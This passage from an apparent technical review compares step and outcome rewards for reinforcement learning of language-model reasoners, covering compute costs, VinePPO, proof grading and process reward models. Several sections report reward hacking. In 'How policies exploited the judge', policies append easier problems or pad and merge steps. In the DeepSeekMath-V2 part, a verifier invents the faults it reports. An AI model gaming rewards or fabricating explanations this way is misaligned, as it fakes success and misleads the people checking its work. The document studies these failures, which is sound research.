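The comparisons so far stop when the faster method has used up its token budget. This could bias them against step rewards, which might catch up if they ran for as long as outcome-only training. Singh and colleagues therefore preregistered a longer study with eight seeds, a 768-token limit and a stricter answer checker. Outcome-only GRPO took 1.29 hours on an A100 GPU to generate its 17 million tokens, and its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 46.7%. Each of the other methods trained for longer than that.

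| Method | Tokens generated in 1.29 hours | Lead at equal tokens | Lead at equal GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four continuations from each cut | 54 million | −6.6 points | −3.3 points |
| One continuation from each cut | 34 million | −4.2 points | −1.1 points |
| VinePPO-style credit, four optimiser steps per batch | 41 million | −3.0 points | −1.1 points |
| Training on two continuations from each cut | 14 million | −4.6 points | −5.2 points |

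None of the four methods beat outcome-only GRPO, but two came close. The 95% interval for the method with one continuation runs from 2.8 points behind outcome-only GRPO to 0.5 points ahead, so it may be just as good. On the average training curves, this method needed 25% more GPU time to reach outcome-only GRPO's final accuracy. The VinePPO-style method's accuracy rose fastest at first and was level with outcome-only GRPO's after about half an hour, then flattened out.

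Training on the continuations did worst. Each policy update took 45 seconds instead of 6, so this method processed fewer tokens than outcome-only GRPO in the same time.

The same study also used a little extra compute to choose problems. A small predictor estimated how often the policy would solve each of 24 candidate problems, and the policy trained mostly on those it was predicted to solve about half the time. For Qwen3-0.6B, the gain was 1.7 points at equal tokens and 1.0 at equal GPU time. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gains were 0.8 and 0.5 points. No step reward matched these small gains.

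### Predicting the result from gradients

Full training runs are expensive, so researchers would like to test a step reward on a few batches first. Singh and colleagues used a measure called gradient efficiency. Let *u* be the update that a reward produces, and let *ĥ* be a separate estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy fastest. The efficiency is

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}\langle u,\hat h\rangle)^2}{\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2}$$

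The numerator is large if the update usually points towards higher accuracy, and the denominator penalises updates that are large or noisy. The formula comes from asking how much one step can help. A step of size η along *u* should raise accuracy by about

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\langle u,\hat h\rangle-\frac{L}{2}\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2$$

where *L* measures how sharply accuracy curves. The best choice of η gives a gain equal to the efficiency divided by 2*L*. Two rewards can then be compared by their efficiencies, since *L* is the same for both.

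Relative to outcome-only GRPO, the rewards with one, two and four continuations had efficiencies of 1.55, 1.60 and 1.63 per update. Dividing by the tokens used gives 0.45, 0.27 and 0.15. The ranking per token matches the ranking in training, as the researchers had predicted. The prediction was fairly easy, however, because the three rewards are almost equally efficient per update, so their ranking depends almost entirely on how many tokens they use. A developer can work that out without measuring any gradients.

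The test did worse on the two critics, which used the same number of tokens. The version that credits changes scored 1.36 and the version that subtracts the prediction scored 1.15, but the second was 1.1 points more accurate after training.

The researchers predicted accuracy from efficiency. For example, a reward with an efficiency of 0.45 per token should reach the same accuracy with the full budget as outcome-only GRPO reaches with 45% of it.

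| Continuations from each cut | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 31.9% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 26.3% |

The rule also predicted average leads of 2.0 and 0.9 points for the two critics during training, but the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0. Across all five rewards, its predictions were too high by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. An error of that size is enough to make a reward with no benefit look worthwhile, though it matters little for a reward that will lose by ten points.

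One reason for the error is that the formula describes a single step from the starting model, with the best step size for each reward. Real training takes many steps at a fixed learning rate, with an optimiser that rescales each update. The policy changes along the way, so an advantage measured at the start may not last.

Under the earlier break-even condition, a step reward saves money only if it increases the GPU time per update by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of updates. An update with one, two or four continuations takes 1.7, 2.4 or 3.8 times as much GPU time as an outcome-only update. If the efficiency per update is taken as the reduction in updates, dividing the increase in GPU time by that reduction gives ratios of about 1.1, 1.5 and 2.3, all above the break-even value of 1. One continuation from each cut comes close to breaking even, which is consistent with the longer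 runs.

### Why VinePPO reported faster training

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's value network, which predicts the chance of success at each point, with estimates from sampled continuations. Their method, VinePPO, samples nine continuations from the start of every reasoning step, calculates the share that succeed, and credits each step with the change in that share. They left PPO's other settings unchanged, so the comparison isolates the effect of estimating credit this way.

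The VinePPO paper compares VinePPO with PPO on two models, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion). On MATH, each update of the larger model took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 seconds with PPO, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates, so PPO took about 1.5 times as long overall. For the smaller model, the paper reports that VinePPO needed nine times fewer updates and that PPO took 3.0 times as long. However, the average update times, 380 seconds for VinePPO and 80 seconds for PPO, would imply that PPO took only about 1.9 times as long. Update times may have changed during training, but the 3.0 figure is harder to rely on than the figure for the larger model.

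VinePPO would almost certainly have done worse than PPO at equal tokens. If a solution has ten steps, nine continuations from each step make 90, or about 45 solutions' worth of text for each rollout. PPO could generate about 46 times as many rollouts with the same number of tokens, which would far outweigh VinePPO's ninefold reduction in updates. VinePPO did better on training time because it generated continuations quickly, at up to 30,000 tokens per second on eight H100 GPUs.

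The results therefore conflict only on GPU time, where the two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Original VinePPO | Version adapted by Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Timed against | PPO with a value network | Outcome-only GRPO |
| Starting models | RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on the dataset | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Continuations | Nine from every reasoning step | Four from each of five fixed positions |
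| Rollouts per batch | 512 | 64 |
| Optimiser steps per batch | 16 | 4 |
| Longest solution | 1,024 tokens | 768 tokens |
| Result | 1.5 to 3.0 times less time to PPO's best accuracy | 1.1 points behind at equal GPU time |

The baseline is probably the most important difference. PPO has to run and train a value network, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that this network was often wrong. They sampled five possible next steps and used 256 continuations from each to find the best one. For most of training, the value network picked the best step little more often than chance. VinePPO replaced this network, which was both compute-intensive and inaccurate. GRPO has no value network, so a method compared with it cannot save that compute or correct those errors.

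VinePPO beat GRPO in final accuracy. Every method in that comparison trained on 64 rollouts per problem, but VinePPO's continuations didn't count towards the limit. In the time VinePPO spent on them, GRPO could have trained on many more rollouts. The timed curves compare VinePPO only with PPO, so they don't show whether GRPO would have caught up.

The training recipe probably matters too. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that more continuations made the smaller model learn faster, even when measured in hours, and that nine worked better than three or one. Singh and colleagues found the opposite for their step reward. VinePPO takes 16 optimiser steps on each batch, so it makes more use of accurate credit before the policy has to generate new samples. It also places its continuations at the boundaries between reasoning steps, where they may be more informative than at fixed positions. A direct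 test would be to run the original VinePPO and a well-tuned GRPO on the same GPUs for the same number of hours.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on compute. At any given training accuracy, VinePPO was more accurate on new problems than the other methods. This could be valuable to a developer with plenty of GPUs but few good problems. *Segment Policy Optimization* gives some support to the concern about GRPO. On GSM8K, GRPO's training accuracy kept rising while its accuracy on held-out problems levelled off early and its solutions became less varied. In Singh's main experiment, outcome-only training went through the 562 problems about eight times, while the run with four continuations didn't finish its first pass. If outcome-only training had run much longer, it might have stopped improving, and the step-reward run might have caught up.

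### Step rewards that don't need continuations

PRIME is the main counterexample to the idea that step rewards never save GPU time, since its reported timings meet the break-even condition. Singh and colleagues didn't train with PRIME, but they did test the gradient of a similar reward and found that it did not tend to point towards higher accuracy. That reward compared the policy with its own starting version, whereas PRIME trains a separate model on outcome labels, so the result is only weak evidence about PRIME.

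Two methods from earlier sections reportedly achieve higher accuracy than GRPO without sampling continuations. Agrawal and colleagues use a PRM only on problems where every rollout fails, and report average accuracy about 20% higher with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% higher with a 7-billion-parameter one. The PRM has 7 billion parameters, and on MATH it would initially score the rollouts for 42% to 46% of problems. Counting generation as one pass and training as three, scoring would add about 50% to the smaller policy's computation and about 10% to the larger one's. The increase in time should be smaller, since generation is slow for the amount of computation it does. A fair test for the smaller policy would still give ordinary GRPO noticeably more updates.

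By the earlier estimate, the token weights in Pala and colleagues' method add at most about 30% to the compute for each update. An outcome-only run with 30% more updates would have to gain another 3.6 points on average to match the method's results. This seems less likely than it does for continuations, where the baseline could have had several times as many updates. However, some of the largest gains are noisy. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, Qwen3-4B rose from 27.8% to 36.7%, or eight more correct answers out of 90 attempts.

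### Where the results may not apply

The matched-compute tests of step rewards used models with at most 4 billion parameters. In a separate sweep of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no step reward exceeded outcome-only GRPO's average gain, but those runs matched the number of updates rather than compute. Singh and colleagues caution that different hardware could change how much compute it takes to generate tokens relative to training on them. If generation took less compute, the step reward with one continuation might break even.

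Solutions were also short, with at most 768 tokens, while current reasoning models can write tens of thousands. With a fixed number of evenly spaced cuts, continuations would use the same share of tokens in longer solutions, but each segment would be longer and its credit less precise. Outcome rewards also become less informative about individual steps as solutions get longer, so step rewards could save more updates than they did here.

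Every problem had a numeric answer that a program could check. This makes outcome rewards unusually cheap and reliable, and therefore hard to beat.

The experiments also leave out PRMs trained on human labels. Once the labels are paid for, such a PRM needs one scoring pass over each rollout instead of 20 continuations. If generation again counts as one pass and training as three, a fixed PRM the size of the policy would add about 25% to the computation for each update, so it would break even on computation if the policy needed 20% fewer updates. The added time could be smaller, at most about 9% by the earlier estimate from PRIME's timings. The developer would also have to recover the cost of the labels and keep the policy from exploiting the PRM. No study here has compared policies trained with human-labelled PRMs to policies trained with outcome rewards on equal total budgets.

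## Tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically

The matched-compute tests all used problems with numeric answers, which a program can check at almost no cost. Someone usually has to judge a mathematical proof, a diagnosis or a legal opinion, so outcome supervision can lose most of its cost advantage on such tasks.

### Why an outcome label can cost as much as step labels

Lightman and colleagues argue that without an answer key, a grader has to look for the first mistake to give either an outcome label or step labels. Suppose a grader reads a ten-step proof in order and finds an error in step 4. The grader now knows the outcome label, "wrong", and the step labels, "right" for the first three steps and "wrong" for the fourth. Writing down the position of the error takes a few more seconds. If the proof is sound, the grader has to read all ten steps for either kind of label.

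Without an automatic checker, the outcome labels in the cost example above would therefore cost about $407,000, as much as the step labels. Recording the error positions as well would add almost nothing to that cost.

The argument holds only if the grader has no quicker way to reach a verdict than reading the steps, and if the first mistake settles the verdict. It covers labels only up to that mistake, since judging later steps takes more time.

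### A proof, a diagnosis and a repair report

The argument applies best to proofs. A grader usually has to find the faulty step to reject a proof. A known counterexample would make this unnecessary, but competition problems usually ask for proofs of true statements, which have no counterexamples. Graders who score whole proofs may also record the errors. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well models grade university-level proofs, 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours scoring proofs, justifying each score and marking where the errors were.

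A developer can avoid grading proofs by having the model write them in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program checks every step. People still have to check that the formal version of a theorem means the same as the original. For this reason, *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, had experts compare each formal theorem with its source.

In medical and legal analyses, checking the steps can take an expert much longer than judging the conclusion. A physician may recognise the right diagnosis in seconds but need much longer to check what the model wrote about each test result. The steps also depend less on one another than in a proof, so the diagnosis may still be right after a first mistake, such as a wrong remark about one blood value. The costs of judging the conclusion and checking the steps are closer when the expert doesn't know the answer and has to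 work through the analysis.

When answers cannot be checked automatically, training on real-world outcomes is usually slow or expensive. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that medical outcomes arrive late and have many causes, financial returns take time, and laboratory tests are expensive. It concludes that process supervision is often the main training signal in such fields. In *FaithMed* (2026), a medical example, a judge scores each step against written criteria, such as whether the model appraises the evidence it has found and applies it properly. The algorithm then compares the step with others that the model took with similar evidence.

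The argument fails when people can judge a result quickly by using it. Suppose an agent writes a 30-step report on why a website is slow and recommends changing one setting. The owner changes it and sees within a minute whether pages load faster, while an engineer might need an hour to check all 30 steps. At $60 an hour for either person's time, the outcome label costs $1 and the step labels cost $60. But the quick test can miss side effects. If the new setting also turned off backups, the owner might not notice for months.

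### What proof graders cost

Published annotation times seem to contradict the equal-cost argument. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that judging 20,904 proofs as right or wrong by hand would take at least 1,200 hours, or about 3.4 minutes per proof. Annotators for *Hard2Verify* needed 90 minutes to grade the steps of one solution, about 26 times as long.

Most of this gap may come from the material being graded. Pandit and colleagues asked for a label on every step, including those after the first mistake, in answers by leading models to recent Olympiad problems. The *ProofVerifier* collection also contains rewritten reference proofs, short calculations and deliberately empty answers. Neither study timed the same graders giving both kinds of label to the same proofs, which would test this directly.

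Yang and colleagues also show how to avoid most of the human work on outcome labels. Three language models judge each proof a total of five times, and the researchers keep the proof only if all five judgments agree. People then check a sample from each combination of problem source, prompt and proof-writing model, and drop the whole combination if they disagree with the models too often. The researchers accepted 18 of the 30 combinations they checked, and in those the models agreed with people 94.3% of the time on average. The checking took less than 100 hours, so at an assumed $100 an hour it cost under $10,000 instead of at least $120,000.

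Experts may agree that a solution is wrong but disagree about where the error is. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two qualified mathematicians independently judged 180 solutions to university-level problems and agreed on the verdict 89.4% of the time. When both rejected a solution, they chose the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time, and chose steps no more than one apart 76.9% of the time. The paper's caption for these numbers still contains instructions for reporting them, so they may be provisional. DeepMind's annotators agreed on the first wrong step far more often, but they were checking solutions to school arithmetic problems.

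This disagreement adds little to the price. Suppose two experts grade every solution and a third settles each disagreement, which takes as long as one grading. If the third expert settles only disagreements about verdicts, each solution takes about 2.11 gradings. By these figures, both experts reject a little under half of the solutions, so settling the error positions as well brings the total to about 2.33, or 10% more. The disagreement is a bigger problem for a developer who pays only one expert per solution, because that expert's error positions will be much less reliable than the verdicts.

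Graders can also find it hard to agree on whole-proof scores that allow partial credit. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions and discussed any scores more than a point apart. Their scores sometimes differed slightly on partly correct proofs, even though each problem had its own marking scheme.

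*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) made it cheaper to label the first error in a solution. A language model shortened each solution by removing dead ends and repeated calculations. Experts then looked for the first error, mostly in solutions on which the current verifier gave inconsistent answers. This produced over 40,000 expert labels. However, the shortened version may leave out an error in the original.

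The training reward also allows for uncertainty about the error's position. A verifier that gets the verdict wrong receives −1, and one that gets it right but places the error *d* steps away receives $\lambda^d$, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a verifier that misses by one step still receives 0.5. Without reference answers, the trained verifier gave the right verdict on 83.1% of test solutions but the exact position on only 71.9%.

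### Written criteria and whole-proof scores

Written criteria can restore some of the cost advantage of outcome supervision, because experts write them once per problem and a model applies them to any number of answers. In JHealthBench-L, the Japanese medical set described earlier, each case took about an hour of physician time to write and review. If judging an answer by hand takes ten minutes, that hour is equivalent to judging six answers, while reinforcement learning may produce hundreds per problem. The model's grades still need checking. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automatic proof grader that uses a reference solution and grading guidelines, but relies on human experts for its main results.

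A grader model can also learn to give the right score for the wrong reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 against written criteria, then trained a verifier to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score. Because the reward depended on the score, the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the correct score while inventing the faults it described.

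The researchers then had experts rate the analyses as well, and trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real. Adding this model's rating to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the same model, from 0.85 to 0.96, and did not change how accurately the verifier scored proofs. Training on outcome labels alone had therefore produced a verifier that scored proofs well but explained its scores less reliably.

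Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so the researchers could automate the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the second model checked every fault it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely. The proof-writing model learned from the verifier's scores and from rewards for assessing its own proofs honestly. The verifier gave each proof a single overall score, but had to look for errors in the argument to do so. With a large amount of compute at test time, the proof-writing model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

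### ScalePRM: repeated checks instead of reference answers

*ScalePRM* trains process reward models without human labels or known answers. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times without seeing the answer. The majority judgment on each step became its label. For example, if 13 of the 16 checks rejected a step, its label would be "wrong". The researchers then picked one written check that agreed with the majority on every step and used it as a training example.

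A PRM trained on the majority labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one whose checker had been given the right answers. Access to the answers apparently biased the checker, which accepted flawed steps in solutions with the right answer and rejected sound steps in solutions with a wrong one. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority labels matched theirs 89% of the time and single checks 76%.

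They then used the PRMs to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The last column below averages the paper's results across its six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward during training | Accuracy with one answer per problem | Accuracy over 16 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Answer checker | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| PRM that only labels steps | 44.1% | 40.3% |
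| PRM that writes out its checks | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The PRM that wrote out its checks trained a better policy than the answer checker did. It may have caught errors in traces that the answer checker rewarded. It also gave the policy some of the abilities of the larger model that produced the PRM's training data, which an answer checker can't do.

Each rollout's reward depended only on the PRM's final verdict, so these gains don't come from dense rewards. In a separate test on three of the benchmarks, written reasoning mattered much more than step labels alone: the policy reached 33.5% with a model that gave only a verdict, 34.0% with one that labelled steps without explanation, and 41.1% with one that explained each label.

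One version that used the error positions did raise accuracy, from 41.1% to 44.0%. It removed the penalty from correct steps in failed solutions, such as the baker's first line, and the credit from wrong steps in successful ones.

Labeling each solution takes about 30,700 tokens if each of the 16 checks is as long as QwQ-32B's average judgment of 1,920 tokens. That is about 2 billion tokens for all 64,000 solutions. At the token price assumed earlier, labeling costs about 10 cents per solution. If that price is for a 7-billion-parameter model and cost rises in proportion to model size, the figure is closer to 45 cents. Labeling the whole dataset would therefore cost between $6,300 and $29,000, compared with $256,000 for human labels at $4 per solution.

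During reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter PRM adds computation to every update because it writes a check of each rollout. If the checks are as long as the solutions, and generation counts as one pass and training as three, they add about 50% to the computation for each update. That compute could have gone toward more updates with the answer checker, so the table doesn't compare the methods at equal compute.

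On a task with no answer key, though, outcome supervision would also need a judge. If the judge must write out its checks to reach a good verdict, labeling the steps adds almost no work, as with human graders. Both methods would then need similar resources per update, and even a small reduction in the number of updates could make step rewards worthwhile.

*ScalePRM* used only mathematics in its experiments, so it is uncertain whether the method works on such tasks. Repeated checks may help less on harder material. Pandit and colleagues found that, on Olympiad solutions, majority voting over up to 16 quick checks barely improved the step labels from a 20-billion-parameter model. Weaker models accepted nearly every step, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the checks share. Letting a model reason for longer helped much more.

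The same study suggests that, for models as for people, judging whether a solution is sound is easier than locating its first error. GPT-5, the best of the 2025 models tested, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sound and faulty solutions) of 89.7% on the first task but only 70.6% on the second.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a different method that does not need answers. It uses a language model's token probabilities to find the most likely first errors across a batch of solutions. The paper reports that reinforcement learning was more stable with the resulting reward than with a PRM trained on ground-truth labels.

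### How policies exploited the judge

The *ScalePRM* policies found several ways to earn reward without solving more problems:

- **Adding an easier problem.** The policy failed the assigned problem, then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRM gave full marks, and test accuracy fell almost to zero. Strict rules about the answer format prevented this.
- **Adding steps.** When the reward included the share of correct steps, the policy split simple arithmetic into many small steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39.
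- **Removing steps.** When the algorithm divided step rewards by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into one step.

The last two exploits are specific to step rewards, so a cheap step judge can create problems that a single verdict avoids. Outcome rewards can also fail when there is no answer key. When the researchers rewarded agreement with the policy's most common answer, training collapsed after 150 steps because the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

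### Training against an exactly known process reward

Measuring how far a policy has exploited its judge is usually hard because nobody knows the true quality of every rollout. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute that quality. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. The policy states the decision and cites the features that explain it. Because there are only 124,416 possible situations, the program can find every smallest set of features that determines a decision.

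The exact reward combines precision *P*, the share of cited features that are relevant, and recall *R*, the share of a sufficient set that the explanation includes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It also subtracts penalties for excessive length and a wrong decision. If three features determine a decision, citing exactly those three gives a score of 1. Citing five irrelevant features as well gives a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.55.

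The researchers then made the reward worse in seven ways, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each version for 150 updates, and measured the policy's true reward during training. The policy's true reward was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two values for one setting, they come from separate runs.

| Reward used for training | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838 and 0.905 |
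| Language model judge | 0.865 |
| Rules with one missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Similar features treated as the same | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Each feature misread 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Decision only (outcome supervision) | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |

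Training on outcomes alone had almost no effect. Nearly every rollout already stated the right decision, so all rollouts in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 updates had no training signal. The test was unfavorable to outcome supervision because the policy had learned to make the decisions before reinforcement learning began, and outcome rewards could help more on a task where the policy often decided wrongly. But the test shows that a policy can make the right decision almost every time while its explanations stay poor.

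Training with two kinds of flawed step judge gave the policy a lower true reward than training on outcomes alone, so a developer with a bad step judge may be better off without one. One kind misread features 15% or 30% of the time, which made its signal too noisy. The other kind ignored irrelevant features, so the policy learned to cite almost everything, which earned nearly full marks while its explanations got worse.

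A judge can be useful without being exact. The language model judge worked about as well as the exact reward because it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing this ranking on examples of known quality before training, which takes little compute because it doesn't involve the policy. Outcome-only rewards ranked pairs of explanations no better than chance, and the sufficiency reward ranked the worse explanation higher about 21% of the time.

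The size of the gap is less certain. In ten further runs with other models and software, the sufficiency reward always did worse than the exact reward, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. All the policies were small, and identifying relevant features is much simpler than judging a legal argument or a proof.

For the same amount of ranking error, judges that scored explanations too high did more damage than judges that scored them too low, so Arunkumar and colleagues advise choosing a strict judge when in doubt. But a strict judge can also reject acceptable solutions. The verifier that Fang and colleagues used reviews each solution eight times and rejects it if any review finds an error. When exactly one review found an error, human experts would have accepted the solution 68.4% of the time.

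## Hard problems and long tasks where success is rare

A free answer checker helps little if the policy almost never gives a right answer. In GRPO, a group whose rollouts all fail contributes nothing to the update, and such groups are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, given 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH, found a right answer to fewer than half of the problems.

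Step rewards look attractive here because they could give a promising failure a higher score than a hopeless one. Whether they can depends on where the step information comes from.

### The chance of a useful group

A group is useful if it contains at least one right answer and one wrong one. If each of *G* rollouts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of a useful group is

$$q(p) = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

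Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaC-GRPO*, use this formula to work out how many rollouts one useful group costs, which is *G*/*q*(*p*) on average. For groups of eight:

| Success rate | Chance of a useful group | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 8 |
| 5% | 33.7% | 24 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 204 |

Larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts needed for each useful group. At a success rate of 0.5%, a group of 64 is useful 27% of the time, so each useful group takes about 233 rollouts. When the success rate *p* is low, the policy has to generate about 1/*p* solutions to get a correct one, regardless of group size.

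Li and colleagues measured how often every rollout in a group fails, using 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles shown as images. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate worked examples, this happened in 99.7% of groups of eight and 99.4% of groups of 16.

The few useful groups can also mislead training. If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If that rollout reached the right answer by luck, the update strongly reinforces a faulty solution.

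*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its rollouts failed. Weaker models fail more often anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that useless groups held training back. In the prompt-selection tests by Singh and colleagues, adding useful groups did not predict where accuracy would rise, but the policies tested could already solve many of the problems.

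### Why continuations fail too

Monte Carlo step rewards depend on continuations that the same policy generates. Averaged over the partial solutions that a policy produces, a continuation succeeds exactly as often as a new rollout. Singh and colleagues' main design uses 20 continuations per rollout. At a success rate of 0.5%, all 20 fail about 90% of the time, and every segment of the rollout then gets zero credit.

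A lucky continuation can make the segment scores less accurate. If one of the four continuations from a cut succeeds, the estimated chance of success there rises from 0 to 25%. The segment before the cut then gets +0.25 and the next one probably gets −0.25, although the true chance may hardly have changed.

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a model's chance of success from various points in correct solutions to five hard problems by having it continue from each point. Accuracy stayed near zero until the partial solution included a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped. Continuations could therefore identify the key step in a solution that contains it, but the policy rarely writes such a solution by itself. A process advantage verifier has the same difficulty if its prover also fails from nearly every point.

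### Other sources of step information

A person or a stronger model can judge the steps of a failed attempt even if the policy has never succeeded. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) proposes this for software agents, which may take tens to hundreds of steps before a test suite returns a single result. Its process reward model scores the steps against written criteria.

The known answer can also provide a signal for individual steps. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method for agents that use tools such as search engines. After each tool call, the method gives a frozen copy of a model the transcript so far and measures the probability it assigns to the correct answer. A call earns credit for raising this probability, even if the agent later fails. The paper reports faster convergence without step labels or a trained critic, though the frozen model still has to process every run.

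Some environments record progress automatically. A household simulator tracks whether the agent is holding the right object, and a proof checker can reject individual lines. For code, a developer can reward the share of tests passed instead of requiring all of them to pass.

Partial credit is risky when the parts depend on one another. When Li and colleagues rewarded partly correct Sudoku grids, the policy solved none of the 9 × 9 puzzles, compared with 21.9% when only a complete solution earned the main reward. A grid can have many correct cells and still contain a mistake that makes it impossible to finish. Partial credit for passing some tests is probably safer when the tests check separate functions of a program.

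### Step rewards for agents

The judge-based method that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping, takes account of which subgoals depend on others.

Suppose a shopping agent has to buy lotion of a certain size and scent below a set price. Size and scent matter only if the product is lotion, but the price limit always applies. Progress is the average weight of the four subgoals (product type, size, scent and price). A broken or unmet subgoal has weight 0, and an achieved one normally has weight 1. If an achieved subgoal lies *d* links below a broken one, its weight falls to $e^{-d}$.

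If the agent has met all four subgoals and then switches to body wash, progress falls from 1 to (0 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 1)/4 = 0.43. The agent earns −0.57 for the switch and +0.57 for switching back to the lotion. Most of the experiments limit each step's reward to between −0.3 and +0.3.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with GiGPO, which assigns credit to each step by comparing actions that different rollouts took from the same state. GiGPO needs no judge, but it learns only from outcomes.

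| Task | Policy size | GiGPO | With step rewards | Equal amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld household tasks | 1.5 billion | 86.9% | 96.9% | 500 updates |
| ALFWorld household tasks | 7 billion | 98.1% | 98.6% | 500 updates |
| Answering questions with a search engine | 7 billion | 39.5% | 41.6% | One pass over the questions |

The 10-point gain on ALFWorld, where success was uncommon at first, is the clearest result. The judge slowed each update somewhat, so the comparison isn't at equal compute. But GiGPO peaked after 200 of its 500 updates, so a few more would probably not have closed the gap. The result comes from one training run of each method, and another pair of runs might give a different gap.

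On WebShop, a simulated online shop, step rewards mostly made training faster. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, they led GiGPO by 5 points after 150 updates, but GiGPO had caught up by update 200. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter GiGPO policy with step rewards. Its success rate rose by 4.2 points, but it ended only 1.5 points ahead of a policy trained equally long with GiGPO alone.

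The design of the step reward had a large effect. When Chen and colleagues treated the shopping requirements as a single chain, success fell from 63.2% to 49.0%, because an early mistake reduced the credit for later work that didn't depend on it. A simpler reward that counted progress only up to the first error helped on ALFWorld, where goals form chains, but hurt on WebShop and the search task. OpenAI's rule of stopping at the first mistake when labeling mathematics can therefore work poorly for agents. On the search task, rewarding progress alone eventually taught the policy to keep searching without answering. Rewarding progress beat GiGPO there only when the reward also encouraged the policy to answer.

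Dividing up the final reward is no substitute for new information. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) tested several ways to distribute it among the turns of a tool-using agent and found that spreading it evenly worked better than concentrating it on turns that a rule of thumb picked out as important. A control that shuffled the credit between turns suggested that concentration itself made the results worse. This criticism doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' method, because its judge adds information that the final reward doesn't contain.

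Getting that information may not require an expensive judge. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes ITPO, which derives rewards for each turn from outcomes. The survey reports that ITPO is competitive with separately trained critics for tutoring and recommendation and uses a fraction of the compute.

Outcome rewards can also work on long tasks if the policy initially succeeds often enough. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent trained on final test results and a penalty for taking too many steps. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. During training, the developers removed problems the agent already solved about two thirds of the time.

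### When to count interactions instead of compute

GPU time is the main expense in mathematics, but on a physical robot each attempt occupies the machine and someone may have to put the objects back afterwards, so the number of attempts can be the better measure of cost. Sampling continuations from an intermediate state is also impractical, because someone would have to restore the scene to that state for each sample.

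Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine designed success visitation matching, published in June 2026, for such tasks. As they describe in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, the method needs only complete episodes, each marked as a success or a failure. A classifier learns to tell the situations and actions in successful episodes from those in failed ones. If it gives an action in some situation a probability *f* of coming from a success, the reward is

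$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{f}{1-f}\right)$$

The constant λ sets the weight of the step reward, and clipping limits its size. Before weighting and clipping, an action with *f* = 0.8 gets a step reward of +1.39, and one with *f* = 0.2 gets −1.39. Because the classifier keeps learning from new episodes, an action can earn credit in a failed episode if similar actions have led to success before.

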